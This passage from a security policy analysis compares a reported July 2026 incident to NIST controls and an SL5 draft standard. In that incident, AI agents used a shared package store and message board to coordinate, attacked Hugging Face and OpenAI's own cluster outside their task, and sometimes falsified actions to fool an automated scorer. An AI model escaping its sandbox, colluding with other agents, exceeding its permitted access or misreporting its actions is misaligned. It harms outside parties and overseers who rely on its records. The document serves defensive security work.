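- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken over the package store. They rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

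The leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. The company had detected several of the signs, but nobody had put them together, so better detection alone would not have solved this problem.

The package store was a compromise between security and productivity that let agents install what they needed without open internet access. Agents could reach it both in ordinary training exercises with a spreadsheet and in hacking tests with safeguards switched off, which are much riskier. Separate rules for each use could have kept the store for the spreadsheet exercises and given the hacking tests a fixed set of software in advance. Researchers would have lost some flexibility only in the most dangerous tests.

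### Controls that already existed

The next table matches weak points in the three cases to controls in SP 800-53. The matches are approximate, and the companies may have had some version of these controls.

| Weak point | Relevant control | First NIST baseline that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Google: confidential files could go to a personal account | SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | None |
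| Google: an authorized user copied files for almost a year | AC-2(12), monitoring accounts for unusual use | High |
| Anthropic: a supplier's worker helped outsiders get in | SA-9, security requirements for outside services | Low |
| OpenAI: agents exchanged messages through a shared service | SC-4, preventing unintended transfers through shared resources | Moderate |
| OpenAI: the package store passed traffic to the internet | AC-4, controlling information flows | Moderate |
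| OpenAI: tests continued or restarted too soon | IR-4, incident handling | Low |

Five of the six controls appear in at least one baseline. In these cases at least, a laboratory would have gained more from applying ordinary controls well than from installing the shielded racks described in the SL5 draft.

Having a control does not guarantee that it works. OpenAI restricted its agents' network access, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package store's software. OpenAI concluded that each security aim needs several independent controls, so that one flaw is not enough to defeat them all. RAND had recommended independent layers of defence in 2024.

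### AI models as insiders

Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat. They left measures specific to such models out of the March draft because, in their view, defences against foreign states already overlap substantially with defences against models. They expect later revisions to cover these measures more directly.

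The July incidents partly support this reasoning, because an SL5 network's isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. The draft also focuses on items that take years to build, whereas a company can add agent-monitoring software much faster.

But the attack on OpenAI's own cluster did not depend on the internet in the same way. The draft provides confined environments for unreviewed code. If these environments share a package store, agents could use the store to communicate and then attack the rest of the research network.

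Many of the draft's rules for human insiders also have no obvious equivalent for models. A company can interview a custodian's referees and rescreen the custodian after 13 months, but it might start 1,000 agents in an afternoon. Two-person approval is also hard to apply to models, because it depends on the approvers deciding independently.

Example – A second agent approves the first agent's code

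Suppose a laboratory shortens the wait for code review by letting one AI agent write a program and another approve it, and each agent has a 1% chance of going along with a harmful change. If their decisions are independent, both will go along with it in one case in 10,000. If they are copies of the same model and the same argument persuades both, the figure could be close to one in 100.

The July records give some reason to worry about the second figure. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and that more than 90% of them joined the attack, even though agents recognized that it was outside their task. These agents were not a random sample, since most had come to the board looking for help. Some other agents read the board and refused to take part.

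Monitoring is also harder. About 7% of the agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one falsified action, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples they saw were small tests, and the falsified actions were aimed at the automated scorer, not people. A laboratory should still record agents' actions from outside the sandbox, where the agents cannot alter the record.

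Leaving out these measures was reasonable for a first draft in March, but it is harder to defend after July. Monitoring rules could wait for a quick update. Rules on whether experiments may share services or network equipment should come sooner, because they affect the network's layout, and the draft is meant to settle such decisions early. The *SL5 Control Catalog* lists "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional assumption, but a laboratory that runs thousands of agents would now struggle to justify leaving it out.

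### Rules revised since July

The SL5 Task Force (2026) does not appear to have revised its draft since the June edition, which predates the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and described new restrictions on internet access, stronger sandboxes and tighter control of model weights. Automated monitors must now read the written reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluations. After an alert of the most severe kind, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the people who received the 27 June alert might have had to stop the test.

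OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is a weak test of how they would handle a different attack.

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Work restarted in stages, as it did at Los Alamos in 2004. An assessment of how security affects research should include shutdowns like this one, which stronger rules might have prevented.

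Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its safeguards to what its models can do.

CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026 for the first time since 2020. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the guide now covers the identities that software uses to log in and the manipulation of AI. SecureWorld did not attribute the revision to the July incidents. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on training AI agents is more directly relevant to those incidents.

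### Thefts of weights, and cases nobody sees

None of these cases included a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. OpenAI mentions no copying of weights in its account of the July incidents, though it moved the weights of the main model involved into restricted storage afterwards.

Weights have also leaked after developers shared them with outsiders. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. These leaks provide little evidence of how well a laboratory can protect weights that it keeps to itself.

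The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not notice the copying, and if it does, it may have reasons to keep quiet. The cases in this section became public through a prosecution, an anonymous source and a disclosure by another victim. OpenAI's agents also caused an outage and attacked a company that was likely to notice, both of which a spy who wanted one file would try to avoid.

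Even a detailed investigation can have large gaps. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public account of both comes mainly from OpenAI. The investigators also had to read more than 1,000 very long records using AI tools that were often unreliable.

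Incident reports also leave out most successful defences. If a control stops 99 of 100 thefts, the public may hear only about the one it missed. Readers also can't tell from the reports how common each kind of attack is. If a company finds one dishonest employee this year and four next year, its staff may have become less trustworthy, or it may have started checking its logs properly.
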